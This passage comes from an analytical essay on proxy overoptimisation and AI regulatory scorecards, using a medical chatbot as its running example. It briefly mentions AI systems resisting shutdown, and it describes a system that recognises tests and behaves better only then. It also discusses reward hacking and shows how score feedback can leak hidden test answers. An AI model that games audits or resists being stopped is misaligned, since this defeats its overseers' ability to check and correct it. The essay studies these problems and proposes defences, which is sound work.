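Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a chatbot against a reward model, offers a direct test because developers can replace the reward model as the chatbot changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current chatbot wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters decided which answer in each pair was better. The researchers used these comparisons to train a new proxy reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters, then trained the chatbot against it.

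Renewing the proxy helped a great deal. With a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the chatbot's KL divergence from its original behaviour exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences when the chatbot was restarted from its original version each time. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every design tested.

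Two of their design choices bear on how to revise a proxy. Reward models trained on the comparisons from every round did better than those trained only on the latest ones, so keeping the old information helped. The other choice was where to start the chatbot in each round, and restarting from the original version was the most reliable. When they continued training the latest version, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. A compromise that started partway between earlier versions improved steadily on average, but some heavily overoptimised runs stayed bad.

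Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's principal cannot restart, because OFF preserves the current state and the next proxy has to begin from there. Although a laboratory can replace an overoptimised chatbot with the old one, a regulator can't restore the habits that patients had before they began using the chatbot. Wolf and colleagues' experiment also favoured renewal because the gold model's judgements left nothing out, as in the work of Aouad and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues did not test what happens when every round of judgements omits the same attribute.

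Researchers have found similar limits with *rubrics*, the lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade another model's answers during training. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains systems to write research reports, changes its rubrics as training proceeds, partly because a single general rubric encourages the system to exploit the grader's biases. Another reason is that criteria written in advance by a language model are limited to what that model had already learned, and don't adapt when the system finds new evidence or behaves in new ways.

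*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that rubrics that change over time respond only to behaviour the system has already produced. By Proposition 4, correcting a fault after it appears is good enough if the system can't do much damage between updates. If it can, the principal has to anticipate new behaviour and write criteria for it before it appears.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a less demanding rule called "chill optimization". The principal builds the best proxy it can, lets the agent optimise it, and stops as soon as true utility starts to fall, then looks for a better proxy and tries again. The principal only needs to know whether things are getting better or worse, so it doesn't have to measure every attribute or know how much utility has changed. Karwowski and colleagues' early stopping in reinforcement learning is similar, but their rule relies on the angle between the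 proxy and true rewards instead of a general impression.

Under these weaker assumptions, the rule doesn't guarantee that the principal will reach the best state or even end up better off than at the start, since utility may fall as soon as the agent begins. If the principal notices every fall at once and can stop the agent immediately, each failed proxy reduces utility only slightly. But stopping doesn't undo the loss, so a principal who is bad at designing proxies could lose a little on each attempt and never make it up.

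Delay makes this worse. Suppose again that the department raises x by 0.5 a year along its budget line, but other researchers take a year to notice that its papers have become less significant, so a fall in utility becomes visible only then. Utility peaks when x is 3.32, and the department stops when x is 3.82, with a utility of about 6.37. If it started at (1, 4.17), it is still much better off than before, and would be with any delay shorter than about 20 months. If it started at (3, 3.585), it is worse off, because from there any delay longer than about six months leaves it with less utility than it started with. As with a fixed calendar, the rule works best for principals who start in a bad state and have the most to gain.

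Even without a delay, a principal may not be able to tell which way utility is moving. If true utility depends on things nobody measures, the principal's general impression may reflect only the things people do measure. The department's head might see a long list of publications and conclude that research is going well.

Attribution is also a problem, because the health of a chatbot's users depends on epidemics, hospital budgets and the weather as well as on the chatbot. A regulator might withdraw a helpful chatbot because health declined during a bad winter, or keep a harmful one after a mild winter. Comparing users with similar people who don't use the chatbot would help, but it would also lengthen the delay.

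Finally, someone has to be able to stop the agent. Neth notes that AI systems may resist being switched off, and that there is some evidence of current language models doing so, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks this problem is probably still easier to solve than building the best proxy for every state. In public policy, the obstacle may instead be an institution that has legal or organisational reasons to keep using a metric after it has stopped working.

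## What changes when the proxy is a pass mark instead of a target?

In the models so far, the agent keeps raising the proxy value as far as its resources allow. A developer that only wants a certificate has no reason to go past the pass mark. If the medical chatbot must refer at least 99% of emergencies, the developer gets the same certificate for 99% as for 99.9%, and can put the resources it saves into features that sell.

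### A pass mark works like a floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about fixed proxies requires a proxy that increases strictly with every listed attribute. A pass-fail result stays the same no matter how far a system exceeds the pass mark, so the theorem does not directly apply to scorecards.

The utility-loss result can still apply to the developer's own payoff, because the developer maximises that payoff and it usually omits some of what the public wants. The scorecard then limits how the developer can do so. A developer that wants to sell its system cannot let a listed attribute drop below its pass mark, so the mark has the same effect as raising that attribute's floor.

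Suppose all the attributes compete for the same resources. An attribute that adds nothing to the payoff ends at its floor, which is the pass mark if the scorecard lists it and its natural minimum if not. Only attributes that add to the payoff can end up higher, because the scorecard doesn't reward exceeding a pass mark and requires nothing of unlisted attributes.

### A worked example

The following example is original and does not come from the literature. The developer of the medical chatbot divides its resources among revenue r, tested safety x and untested safety y. Tested safety might be the referral of emergencies, and untested safety might be whether reassured patients still see a doctor in time. Each has an arbitrary scale, x and y have floors of 0, and the constraint is

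2ʳ + 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 24.

Society values r + x + y, counting revenue r because it reflects how useful customers find the chatbot. The developer maximises r + 0.25y, giving y a small weight because some patients who come to harm will complain or leave. It gains nothing from x except the certificate.

The developer therefore keeps x as low as the scorecard allows. If the scorecard doesn't test y, the developer spends four times as much of its remaining budget on revenue as on y, because it values revenue four times as much.

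| Scorecard | r | x | y | Society's total | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 6.40 | 4.75 |
| x at least 2 | 4.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 4.50 |
| x at least 3 | 3.68 | 3 | 1.68 | 8.36 | 4.10 |
| x at least 4 | 2.68 | 4 | 0.68 | 7.36 | 2.85 |
| y at least 3 | 3.91 | 0 | 3 | 6.91 | 4.66 |
| x and y both at least 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9.00 | 3.75 |

As the pass mark on x rises from nothing to 4, untested safety falls from 2.20 to 0.68. Society still gains at first, because tested safety starts so low that improving it takes few resources. When the mark is 2, a small increase in x lowers r and y by only a fifth of that increase each. At 3, each falls by half the increase, so the gain and the loss cancel out. At 4, each falls by twice the increase.

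The best pass mark for a test of x alone is therefore 3. The ideal loss is 0.64, since the best feasible total is 9.00. If society starts from the state without a scorecard, the actual loss is negative for any mark up to about 4.22. Above that, society is worse off with the scorecard than without one, even though the listed attribute keeps improving. Overoptimisation can therefore happen with pass marks too, but the regulator causes it by setting the mark too high.

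The weight of 0.25 on y in the developer's payoff also protects society from a low floor. If y could fall as far as −100, none of the figures in the table for tests of x would change, because the developer would never let y fall that far. If the payoff gave y no weight, y would end at its floor whatever the mark on x. With a mark of 3 and a floor of −100, society's total would be about −93. To judge a scorecard, a regulator therefore has to know which unlisted attributes the developer has its own reason to protect.

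### Adding an item and swapping one for another

When the pass mark on x is 3, untested safety, y, is the most neglected attribute. A unit of budget would add 2.5 times as much to society's total if spent on y instead of x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule for revising a proxy is to list the attributes where extra resources do the most good. Under that rule, the regulator should now list y.

If the regulator replaces the test of x with a test of y with a pass mark of 3, society's total falls from 8.36 to 6.91. The new test raises y from 1.68 to 3, but x falls from 3 to 0. Keeping the test of x and adding the test of y instead raises the total to 9.00.

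The rule fails here because it assumes an agent with no aim beyond the proxy. When an attribute is dropped from the proxy, an efficient agent of that kind lowers it only as far as the new proxy requires. The developer also wants revenue, so once the regulator stops testing x, the developer moves all the resources x was using into revenue and y.

If the scorecard had room for only one test, the regulator should keep the test of x. The best pass mark on y alone, about 3.52, gives a total of only 7.05. Without a test, the payoff already leads to some y but no x, so testing x makes more difference. A regulator that wants to retire an item should therefore consider what would happen to the attribute without a test, as well as its current level.

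Adding items also has limits. With x at 3, a test of y helps if its mark is between 1.68 and 3.68. A lower mark changes nothing, and a higher one leaves too little for revenue. If x is already at 4, adding a mark of 3 for y would leave none of the budget of 24 for revenue, so the developer would presumably give up on certification.

The developer's interests also differ from society's. Replacing the test of x with the test of y would raise the developer's payoff from 4.10 to 4.66, whereas adding the test of y would lower it to 3.75. A developer consulted on the next edition of the scorecard would therefore have reason to support the replacement.

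### Rewarding one task among several

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a similar problem in employment. They considered whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills tested.

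The answer depends on how an agent's tasks affect each other's cost. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides effort among several tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. Two tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, and *complements* if it makes that effort less costly. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the same distinction and places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in the same principal-agent family.

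If the principal can measure only one of two tasks and risk plays no role, the best bonus per unit of the measured task is that unit's value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose basic skills are measured, higher-order thinking isn't, and a unit of each is worth 1. If each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of higher-order thinking, the best bonus is 0.5. If the tasks are complements and each extra unit of basic skills adds half a unit of higher-order thinking, the best bonus is 1.5. If the agent dislikes risk, uncertain measurements reduce the best bonus.

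Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus for the part of a job that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a building contractor whose timeliness the homeowner can measure but whose care and courtesy they can't. They assume that the job is worthless without any care, that the contractor can move attention freely between timeliness and care, and that the contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Any bonus for timeliness would then draw all of the contractor's attention away from care. With a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to favour either and will divide the work as the homeowner asks.

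A regulator can't put a developer on a fixed wage, because the developer earns revenue from customers. But Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. In the worked example, a tax could reduce the weight of revenue in the developer's payoff from 1 to 0.25. The developer would then value r and y equally, so with x at least 3 it would lower r from 3.68 to 3 and raise y from 1.68 to 3. The total for society would then reach its maximum of 9.00 without any test of y.

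Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI systems trained on a reward. Their agent gives some weight to the evaluation and the rest to the principal's true objective. They prove that the agent never puts more effort than is optimal into dimensions the evaluation leaves out, and usually puts in less, so the principal falls short of the best outcome. They call this a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

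Their comparison is with the best outcome, so it measures the ideal loss and gives little information about the improvement guarantee. Suppose an agent with the same budget of 24 gives three-quarters of its weight to an evaluation that rewards r and x at their true value, and a quarter to society's total, so that it values r and x at 1 each and y at 0.25. The agent ends with r and x at 3.42 each and y at 1.42. The total is 8.25, which is below the best total of 9.00 but well above the 6.40 that society gets without a scorecard.

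Wang and Huang also expect evaluations to cover a smaller share of what matters as AI systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every tool adds at least one dimension of quality and every pair adds another, ten tools bring at least 55 dimensions and twenty bring at least 210. If the scorecard only doubles in length when the number of tools doubles, the share it covers falls by about half. How much harm this does depends on whether the new dimensions compete with the listed ones and whether the developer already has a reason to look after the new ones.

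### Rewards above the mark

A reward and a pass mark can lead to the same state. In the worked example, paying the developer 0.625 for each unit of x has the same effect on r, x and y as requiring x to be at least 3. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if the principal can measure a task without error, a suitable bonus can set it at any level.

The mark and the reward have different effects when circumstances change. Suppose better technology doubles the developer's budget from 24 to 48. With the mark still at 3, the developer leaves x at 3 and puts all the new resources into revenue and y, for a total of 11.00. With the reward of 0.625, it raises x to 4 and the total reaches 11.36. Society would get the same total if the regulator raised the mark to 4. A fixed mark can therefore become too low when the developer's budget grows.

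Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, try to give developers a reason to exceed the pass mark. They compare the usual pass mark to the standard for N95 masks, which must filter at least 95% of airborne particles. Under their proposal, the regulator would bar any model below the threshold, pair the rest at random and reward the developer of the more compliant model in each pair, for example with a tax credit or faster approval. They prove that rational developers would then exceed the threshold, and they report over 20% more compliance and 15% more participation than under baseline rules.

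A premium restores the developer's incentive to keep raising the proxy, which the pass mark had removed. Whether this helps the public depends on what the measure leaves out. It helps if the mark is too low, as it is after the budget doubles. With the original budget and a mark of 3, any premium that raises x further lowers society's total, because the developer takes the resources from r and y.

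### Weak marks can lower safety

In the worked example, a pass mark that the developer already meets has no effect. It can have an effect when two companies build a product together. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a *generalist*, which develops a general-purpose AI system, and a *specialist*, which adapts it for a particular use. For the medical chatbot, the generalist would be the company that trains the language model, and the specialist would be the company that turns it into a medical product.

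The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies agree how to share the revenue, and then the generalist builds its system to some level of safety. The specialist can raise that level before the product goes on sale, or walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Safer products earn more revenue, but each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

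In their numerical case, revenue equals final safety and each company's cost equals the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, final safety is 0.50. The table assumes that the companies always share revenue equally.

| Minimum safety | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
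| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the specialist must meet a minimum safety level of 0.49, the generalist can stop investing in safety. The specialist will raise safety to 0.49 anyway, because it must do so to sell the product and can still make a small profit. The generalist loses a little revenue but saves all the money it would have invested in safety, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues find the same fall when the companies renegotiate their shares after learning the rule.

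The fall can be larger. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist keeps investing because it would lose too much revenue by leaving the work to the specialist. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, but the specialist does nearly all the work and keeps no profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that such a harmful minimum always exists in the one-attribute version if costs are quadratic, the rule binds only the specialist, and the two companies share revenue. The minimum is below the level of safety the companies would have reached without regulation. The researchers also found that rules could backfire in simulations where the companies choose both safety and performance. In an example with one generalist and three specialists, a rule for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of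 the three uses.

In this case the rule measures exactly the safety that the public wants, but it leaves out one of the companies. With suitable pass marks for both, safety can rise to 1.00 and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. They need a binding rule for both to reach this outcome, because it makes each company's promise credible to the other. Under an informal agreement, the specialist would gain by cutting its investment once the generalist had finished.

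This result depends on how the market is modelled. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a different market and finds that a minimum for the finished products does not reduce the companies' investments, although a very strict one may lead firms to stop using the general-purpose model. A moderate minimum for that model's provider always helps if the firms using the model also invest in safety. Neither paper measures what companies have done under an actual rule. Laufer and colleagues' result still gives a regulator reason to check who currently provides the safety it is about to require, and whether the mark would let them provide less.

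### Separate marks and weighted totals

A regulator with several tests can set a mark for each or combine the results into one weighted score, as Bornstein and colleagues suggest. Suppose a certificate for the medical chatbot requires a weighted score of 90%, with accuracy weighted at 80% and emergency referrals at 20%. A chatbot that answers 99% of the medical questions correctly would pass even if it referred only 54% of emergencies.

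This danger is smaller when each further improvement costs more than the last. In the worked example, suppose the regulator requires x + y to be at least 6, rather than x and y each to be at least 3. The developer then chooses x = 2.82 and y = 3.18, and society's total is 8.98, almost the same as with separate marks. Letting x fall further would require extra y, which soon becomes too expensive.

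A weighted total can even do better than separate marks if the regulator misjudges the resources each attribute needs. If x turns out to need only a quarter of the expected resources, separate marks of 3 give a total of 9.81, while requiring x + y to be at least 6 gives 9.92, because the developer moves some effort to the attribute that needs fewer resources. Separate marks matter most when a developer can offset a large shortfall using few resources, or when the public would not accept the shortfall whatever it got in return.

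A single test can also contain a weighted total, because an overall failure rate averages over groups of users and weights each group by its share of use. This average can hide a high failure rate in a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) calculates the effect for a certificate that requires convincing evidence that a system fails less than 5% of the time. In its hypothetical example, the system fails 15% of the time for a small group of users and 2% of the time for everyone else.

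| Group's share of use | Overall failure rate | Chance of passing with 400 test cases | Chance of passing with 1,600 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 85% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 33% | 91% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 4% | 9% |

More test cases make the problem worse here, because they give the auditor more confidence in an average that is in fact below 5%. An auditor needs 312 cases from the small group to have at least an 80% chance of certifying an acceptable system for that group. If the group makes up 1% of use, collecting those cases by sampling from everyone takes about 31,200 cases. An auditor who can find the group's cases directly would need only the 312, so naming the group on the scorecard could save a great deal of testing.

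The same table shows that a developer may have to aim well beyond the stated mark. With 400 cases, a system passes only if it fails on 11 or fewer (2.75%). A system with a true failure rate of 3.3% meets the 5% standard but passes only a third of the time. With 1,600 cases, the same system passes 91% of the time. A more precise test therefore lets a developer aim closer to the mark.

### Who chooses the test conditions

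A test result can rise without any improvement in the attribute it measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test. A developer may similarly be able to raise a system's result by influencing the test conditions. In the worked example, if favourable conditions let a chatbot with an x of 1 pass a mark of 3, society's total would be 7.28 instead of 8.36.

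deVadoss studied a developer that declares how people will use its system, after which an auditor draws test cases in the declared proportions. A developer whose chatbot handles coughs well and chest pain badly could claim that nearly all its users ask about coughs. He simulated 500 cases, each with eight kinds of use and a failure rate between 1% and 12% for each kind. The developer could shift its declaration towards the kinds of use where the system failed no more than 5% of the time.

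In 421 of the 500 cases, the true overall failure rate was above 5%, so the system should not have passed. These systems passed 0.2% of the time when developers declared honestly. When developers could misdeclare without penalty, the same systems passed 45.7% of the time under the same pass mark.

His remedy is a charge that grows with the square of the difference between declared and actual use. Suppose a developer declares an even split between two kinds of use when the true split is 80 to 20. The squared differences add up to 0.18. At a penalty weight of 10, the developer pays an extra 1.8 times the certificate's value for the false declaration, so lying isn't worth it.

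| Penalty weight | Cases where honesty was the developer's best choice | Unacceptable systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2% |

No finite penalty makes every developer completely honest, because the gain from a lie is proportional to its size, while the penalty grows with the square of its size and so is much smaller for a very small lie. deVadoss argues that the regulator needs only a limit on how much extra failure a declaration can hide, not complete honesty.

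A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave better. deVadoss considered a system that fails 6% of the time in real use, but 60% less often when it recognises a test. It passes the audit 74% of the time if it recognises every test, and 9% of the time if it recognises half of them. He proposes that the auditor instead choose a random sample of real uses in advance, keep the choice secret and review those cases afterwards. Because the system can't detect which cases will be reviewed, it then passes only 0.2% of the time.

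These results all come from simulations and calculations with invented failure rates, so they show how the mechanisms could work but don't estimate how often developers misdeclare. Both remedies also require the regulator to see what people actually ask the chatbot, and someone independent of the developer to judge whether its answers were failures. That judgement may be possible within days for emergencies, but it could take months for a patient who put off seeing a doctor.

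## What happens when developers adapt to each revision?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent treats each proxy as if it were the final one. A developer, however, knows that the regulator will revise the scorecard again, so it can choose this year's results with next year's pass marks in mind and learn from every attempt at a hidden test. Repeated revision can also give disappointing results when the developer does not plan ahead in this way.

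### Holding back to keep the next mark low

A fixed pass mark can become too low as developers' resources grow, so a regulator has good reason to raise it when results improve. Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that Soviet planners likewise raised a factory's target in later years if it met the current one, which weakened the manager's incentive to meet it. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise that weighs the reward for better results now against the harder targets those results will bring.

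Suppose the medical chatbot must refer 95% of emergencies and does so without extra work. Reaching 98% would cost the developer £1 million a year. While the mark is 95%, the developer can advertise its 98% result and earn an extra £1.5 million a year. Once the mark rises to 98%, every certified chatbot reaches it and the extra sales disappear. The table shows the developer's gains over two years, in millions of pounds, compared with staying at a fixed mark of 95%.

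| Rule for the second year's mark | Developer's results | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 95% | 98%, then 98% | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Equals the first year's result | 98%, then 98% | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Equals the first year's result | 95%, then 98% | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

With a fixed mark, the developer reaches 98% in both years. If its own result sets the next mark, it does better by holding back for a year. If the regulator revises the mark every year indefinitely, exceeding it once brings £0.5 million now and costs £1 million in every later year, so a developer that plans ahead never exceeds it. In that case, the public would be better off if the regulator had promised not to revise. Referrals don't fall below 95% in any of these cases, so the ratchet effect adds to the ideal loss but does not by itself break the improvement guarantee.

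The problem comes from the regulator's freedom to act on what it learns. Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied relationships without commitment, in which one party is free to use the information the other reveals. A regulator could commit by publishing the marks for the next five years, but it would then have to ignore evidence that they are too low. In Bhaskar's model, where people are still learning about the job, the problem is so severe that no level of effort between the lowest and the highest is achievable in the current period.

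Competition may discourage developers from holding back. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments with firms and workers, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. The comparison is loose because a developer usually can't take its chatbot to a rival regulator. Competition between developers could work differently. If a rival is going to publish a score of 98% anyway, the pass mark will rise whatever the developer does, and holding back only loses customers. But if each developer expects the others to hold back, none has a reason to publish a high score first. A regulator that recorded only passes and failures would give developers less to hide, but it would also know less about where to set the next pass mark.

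### When new test cases stop helping

Progress can stall even if developers hide nothing. A *dynamic benchmark* is a test that people keep extending with cases that the latest models got wrong. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses repeated rounds in which model builders train a classifier on the current dataset and annotators then look for cases that it misclassifies. The next dataset mixes the original cases with the failures from every previous round. At the end, the classifiers from all rounds vote on each case.

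Under the model's optimistic assumptions, annotators find every kind of failure and a perfect classifier exists. If builders could also fit every dataset perfectly, no two classifiers would make the same mistake, and a majority vote of three classifiers would always be right.

Suppose instead that each classifier errs on up to 1% of its dataset, and that every dataset gives equal weight to its parts.

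1. The first classifier errs on 1% of the original cases.
2. The second dataset is half original cases and half failures of the first classifier. An error rate of 1% overall means at most 2% on either half. The second classifier therefore repeats at most 2% of the first one's mistakes, or 0.02% of all cases.
3. The third dataset has three equal parts, so the third classifier errs on at most 3% of any part. It repeats mistakes of the first classifier on at most 0.03% of all cases and mistakes of the second on at most 0.06%.

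The vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers err, which is at most 0.11% of cases. In general, if the error on each dataset is ε, three rounds reduce the vote's error to a multiple of ε². This requires the original dataset to resemble the cases that matter, and the bound weakens the more they differ.

Further rounds have no such guaranteed benefit. Shirali and colleagues prove that the error can remain at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds are run and however the organisers weight the data and the votes. They attribute this to forgetting. With equal weights, each new round shrinks the old failures' share of the dataset. Once the dataset has a hundred parts, a classifier can fail one completely and still have an error of only 1%. A separate pass mark for each year's failures would prevent that particular lapse. The theorem describes the worst case, and the two bounds in the example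 (0.11% and 0.00125%) are far apart, so extra rounds may still help somewhat.

Disagreement about the right answers makes things worse. Suppose doctors disagree about 5% of the questions, so that the labels on them are effectively random, and a classifier makes real mistakes on at most another 1%. Any classifier gets about half of the disputed questions wrong, or 2.5% of all questions, so at least 71% of the failures that annotators report are disputed questions. These questions then make up at least 38% of the next dataset, up from 5%. Shirali and colleagues prove that this concentration persists for a number of rounds proportional to the share of random labels divided by ε. Classifiers trained on such data may do unexpectedly badly on ordinary questions.

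A more complex design does better. The organisers run three rounds, combine the classifiers by vote and treat the result as a single model. Annotators collect that model's failures, and the organisers start another three rounds from the enlarged dataset. Once they have three combined models, they combine those by vote too. The error falls to a multiple of ε³, but no further in the worst case. This takes nine rounds of annotation, one after another, and Shirali and colleagues knew of no real dynamic benchmark with more than 20 rounds.

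They also simulated the simpler process on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and SNLI (pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model has to judge). They kept only the examples that an initial model had classified correctly, so zero error was possible. Over 100 runs on the photographs and 50 on the sentences, the voting error levelled off above zero. On the photographs, runs that went badly early on stayed bad. The simulations used small models, and the remaining error could differ for large ones, but even a small error matters if it falls mostly on emergencies.

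### How repeated feedback wears out a hidden test

A regulator can keep a test secret so that developers can't train on it, but every score it releases reveals something about the hidden answers. Suppose a hidden test has 400 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits sheets of random answers. The developer reverses every answer on any sheet that scores below 50%, so the sheets now agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. After 400 sheets, taking the most common answer to each question would score about 79% on the hidden test, and after 1,600 sheets about 94%. On new questions, the developer would still get only half right.

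*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) builds on two defences from 2015. The *reusable holdout* compares a result on the hidden cases with the result on the developer's own data, and reveals information about the hidden cases only when the two clearly differ. The *Ladder* reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Both release less information about the hidden test, so it stays useful for longer.

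Mittal and Gupta ask how far an apparent improvement can exceed the real one. In their *sealed audit*, the developer cannot see, choose or alter the test cases, and the auditor measures the system's error on the same cases after every update. The auditor adds each fall in error to the developer's total and subtracts each rise. The intermediate measurements cancel, so the total is the first measured error minus the last. Only inaccuracies in those two measurements can distort the total, however many updates there are. The apparent improvement therefore exceeds the true one by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between measured and true error for any system the developer could produce.

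A scorecard must deduct credit when a result gets worse. Otherwise a developer could let a result slip one year and earn credit for restoring it the next. In an experiment without these deductions, this loophole overstated progress in all 20 runs.

The size of Δ depends on how many different systems the developer could reach. If that number is N, the error lies between 0 and 1 and the test has n random cases, then with 95% probability Δ is at most

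√(log(40N) / 2n).

With 10,000 cases, 2Δ is about 4.6 percentage points for 1,000 possible systems and 5.9 for a million. But N has to include every system that the feedback could have led to, not only those the developer submitted. If a large neural network can fit any pattern of answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions, N is at least 2 to the power of 10,000. The bound then exceeds 100 percentage points, which is too large to guarantee anything.

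Mittal and Gupta tested this with an attacker that saw only scores and made 8,000 queries against 200 hidden cases. Apparent progress exceeded true progress by 3.24 on their scale of prediction error, about twice the 2Δ limit of 1.64. Scoring each query on a fresh random subset of the cases reduced the excess to 1.37, which is within the limit but still large. Rounding the scores, using the Ladder or releasing only a single final score eliminated the excess. The attack succeeded in every run with 800 cases or fewer and in none with 3,200 or more.

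A certifier can preserve the meaning of the score by limiting the number of attempts and reporting little more than the verdict, but this does not widen what the test covers. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't establish that the audit captures everything a deployer cares about.

### Accepted updates that add up to a loss

A regulator may have an accurate test and still approve a series of updates that make a system worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that propose changes to themselves, where an automated check accepts or rejects each change. In one construction, the check counts how many tasks a system completes correctly within a time limit. The true score also counts correct answers that arrive late. The table applies the construction to six tasks.

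| Version | Correct and on time | Correct but late | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and ruins another. The check counts the gain but not the loss, because the ruined task was already over the time limit and scored nothing. It accepts all three updates, and the system loses half of its true score. Nobody games the test, and every decision is correct by the check's standard. For the medical chatbot, the time limit might be a one-month trial. A series of updates could improve patients' health at one month while more of them develop complications within a year.

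Here the check is incomplete because of its time limit, and the construction shows that repeating such a check doesn't make it safer. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the quick check for each update and occasionally re-evaluating the system with a larger budget. After the second update, a test without the time limit would show that the true score had dropped from 6 to 4. If the operators had kept the original version, they could restore it.

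The larger budget has to be large enough to reveal delayed losses, since a six-month trial would still miss complications that take a year to appear. The regulator also has to re-evaluate before the losses become serious, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's principal has to revise the proxy before the agent has moved too far. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the losses can grow when whoever proposes the updates adapts to the evaluation schedule. If long trials take place every third year, for instance, a developer might make its riskiest changes just after one.

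### When hidden tests beat announced ones

If developers do harm by anticipating a check, evaluators could make it unpredictable, but that can't make it perfect. Moser and colleagues prove that if programs may run for any length of time, no fully automated check that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if not. Hiding the check prevents a developer from writing that program, but the program still exists. Randomising the check doesn't remove the problem either, if it must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every input.

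Secrecy can still change what developers do. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares a test to police who can watch only part of a road. Drivers who know where the police are will slow down there and speed elsewhere. Drivers who don't know may slow down everywhere, or decide that the risk is small enough to speed everywhere.

Suppose a regulator knows of ten hazards in medical chatbots but can test for only two, and a chatbot must pass both tests. The certificate is worth £20 million to the developer. The regulator either announces the two hazards in advance or draws them at random after the developer has finished the chatbot.

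| Cost of fixing one hazard | Hazards fixed if the regulator announces the two | Hazards fixed if it draws two at random |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 2 | 10 |
| £5 million | 2 | 0 |
| £12 million | 0 | 0 |

With a random draw, a developer that fixes nine hazards has only an 80% chance of passing, so stopping at nine saves the cost of one repair but loses £4 million on average. The developer therefore fixes all ten if each repair costs less than £2 million, and none if each costs more. Hidden tests are much better than announced ones when repairs are cheap, but worse when repairs are moderately expensive. Lazear similarly concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard and keep them vague for abler pupils.

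Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, find a different reason for uncertainty that applies even when the principal can measure everything. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the syllabus the examiners would test. In their model, a principal wants two tasks done, and an agent who privately knows which is easier divides effort between them. They prove that no announced choice of linear contracts, which pay a fixed rate for each task, can get the agent to work on both tasks whichever one is easier for that agent.

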